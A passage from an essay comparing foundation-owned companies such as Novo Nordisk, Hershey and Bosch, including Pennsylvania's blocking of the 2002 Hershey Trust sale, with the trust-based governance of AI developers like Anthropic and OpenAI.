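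The dispute has also affected other foundations. *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) quotes the Carlsberg Foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, as saying she would never do what Sørensen did. In the same article, a professor at Copenhagen Business School warned that the case could hurt foreign investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. The upheaval inside Novo Nordisk has continued, and eight members of its executive team have left or announced their departure since spring 2025 (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026, *Otte udskiftninger på to år*).

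### The Hershey sale that Pennsylvania stopped

About a century ago, the chocolate maker Milton Hershey set up a trust that supports a boarding school for children in need. In 2002 the trust held 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods and 31 percent of its common stock, according to the Southeast Missourian. That July, its trustees announced that they might sell this controlling stake. They said publicly that they had a duty to diversify the trust's assets (Education Week, 2002).

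They reasoned, conventionally, that a school that depends on one chocolate company will be in trouble if people stop buying its chocolate. Robert Sitkoff, a Harvard expert on trusts, made the same argument years later in Fortune (2016), when Hershey still accounted for more than two-thirds of the trust's investments. The proposed sale attracted an offer of about $12 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and a joint offer of $10.2 billion from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes.

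Residents of the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company, protested, and so did former pupils. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale. The case developed as follows:

1. On August 19 the county's Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, ordered the trustees to explain why it should not hold a hearing on any proposed sale, as the adjudication in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002) records.
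2. In September Judge Warren Morgan temporarily blocked the sale because it could do irreparable harm to the community, according to PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*.
3. The trustees appealed. Their lawyer called Fisher's claim of authority over a charitable trust unprecedented, Fox News reported, while Fisher's deputy replied that nothing showed a need to sell.
4. The trustees gave up the sale before any court had decided whether they were entitled to make it.
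5. In October Morgan lifted the order, which no longer had a purpose, but told the trustees to notify the attorney general promptly if they ever planned to sell control again. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* describes this ruling.

The separation of votes from equity therefore survived at Hershey against the wishes of the people who held the votes. Public officials protected workers and neighbours who had no vote in the company, as supporters of outside supervision hope they will. But the trust's beneficiaries were the school's pupils, who had an interest in a safer investment. Fisher was running for governor at the time and had an interest in pleasing local voters.

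Other shareholders lost the chance to sell at the price Wrigley had offered. By 2008, Hershey's investors had earned almost nothing in five years, even counting dividends, while Nestlé's had earned 19 percent a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008). The blocked sale cannot explain all of the difference in returns, since Nestlé was a much larger and more varied business.

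The trust still controlled Hershey in 2016, with 81 percent of the votes, when the board rejected a $23 billion offer from the snack company Mondelez. The arrangement lasted even though, according to Fortune (2016), Hershey's defences had come to look weaker because of an investigation into the trust and a controversy surrounding the attorney general, who supervised the trust.

### Do AI developers have what made these companies last?

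The clearest common feature is that the controllers cannot easily sell their votes. Novo Nordisk's foundation has a legal obligation to keep control, and a court stopped Hershey's trustees from giving it up. In Denmark, a government agency, the Foundation Authority, must approve any change to a foundation's charter. AI developers have weaker versions of this protection. Anthropic's trust can't sell its special share to the highest bidder, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board can surrender its special shares, although it must first notify California.

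A company can raise huge amounts of capital without diluting its controllers' votes. Novo Nordisk's published figures imply that its A shares make up about 24 percent of its capital. The company could issue 1.7 new B shares for every existing share of either class before the foundation lost its majority of the votes, and by then the foundation would own only about 10 percent of the equity. Anthropic's trust and founders are safer still, because new shares don't dilute their votes at all.

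Unlike AI developers, foundation-owned companies can pay for their own growth. They tend to expand slowly, borrow little and reinvest steady profits, so no supplier or lender can make demands on them. The average Danish foundation-owned company would take about eight years to increase its revenue by 45 percent, which Anthropic did in one recent quarter. Anthropic's profits are also small compared with its computing bills, so its trustees could keep all their votes and still have to consider what a chip supplier wants.

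Voting control does not protect a company from faster rivals. Novo Nordisk had a patented drug and still lost its lead within about four years, and its foundation responded by demanding more speed. AI developers can lose a lead within months. Bosch is also under strain. Its chief executive resigned unexpectedly in June 2026 while the group was cutting thousands of jobs (ntv, *Bosch-Chef Hartung tritt überraschend zurück*, 2026), and *Bosch-Chef Stefan Hartung geht vorzeitig* (Weber and Schmale, 2026) describes the group as losing money. Bosch has no outside shareholders, so it can absorb a few bad years without anyone demanding the votes in return for rescue money. An AI developer that fell behind would probably need new investors when its bargaining power was lowest.

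American law restricts foundation ownership more than Danish law does. Since 1969 it has limited a private foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Congress feared that foundations would neglect charity for business and compete unfairly with companies that paid tax. Thomsen explains that a foundation over the limit owes a tax of 10 percent of the excess holding's value, and then 200 percent if it doesn't sell the excess in time. A private foundation with half the voting stock of a $1 trillion AI developer would have an excess of $300 billion and would owe $30 billion at first and $600 billion later. The rule doesn't cover every charity or purpose trust, so American founders have some alternatives, but it blocks the structure that Danish founders usually use.

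The Danish Foundation Authority can also demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer, and replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does. It checks only whether the foundation obeys the law and its charter, and it has no say in business decisions. A similar regulator for an AI company could punish trustees who ignored a duty to put safety first, but it could not decide whether a particular model was safe. Two attorneys general have a comparable role over OpenAI's Foundation. Anthropic's trust had no such supervisor under its 2023 rules. This is probably the easiest gap to fill, because the trust could give a public official the right to sue trustees who neglect its purpose without giving that official any say in the business.

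### Survival and the public interest

A foundation can keep control for a century without doing the public much good. Most foundation charters include preserving the company as a goal, and the Bosch Industrietreuhand's task is to protect Bosch. The same legal tools would preserve a harmful company just as well. Patagonia's purpose is more clearly public, but its arrangement is only four years old.

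There is some evidence that foundation ownership has wider benefits. Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies pay their employees well and dismiss them less often, and that their dividends support research and charity. The lower dismissal rate is an average, and individual companies can still make large cuts, such as Novo Nordisk's 9,000 job cuts.

Profit, growth, risk and survival are easy to measure from company accounts, but they don't show whether a company will give up profit to protect outsiders when it should, which is the purpose of an AI trust. Drug companies could provide a useful test, because they sometimes have to decide whether to withdraw a profitable product that may be harming patients. If foundation-owned drug companies withdrew such products sooner than investor-owned ones on equally strong evidence of harm, that would be better support for AI trustees than more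 evidence that foundation-owned companies last a long time.
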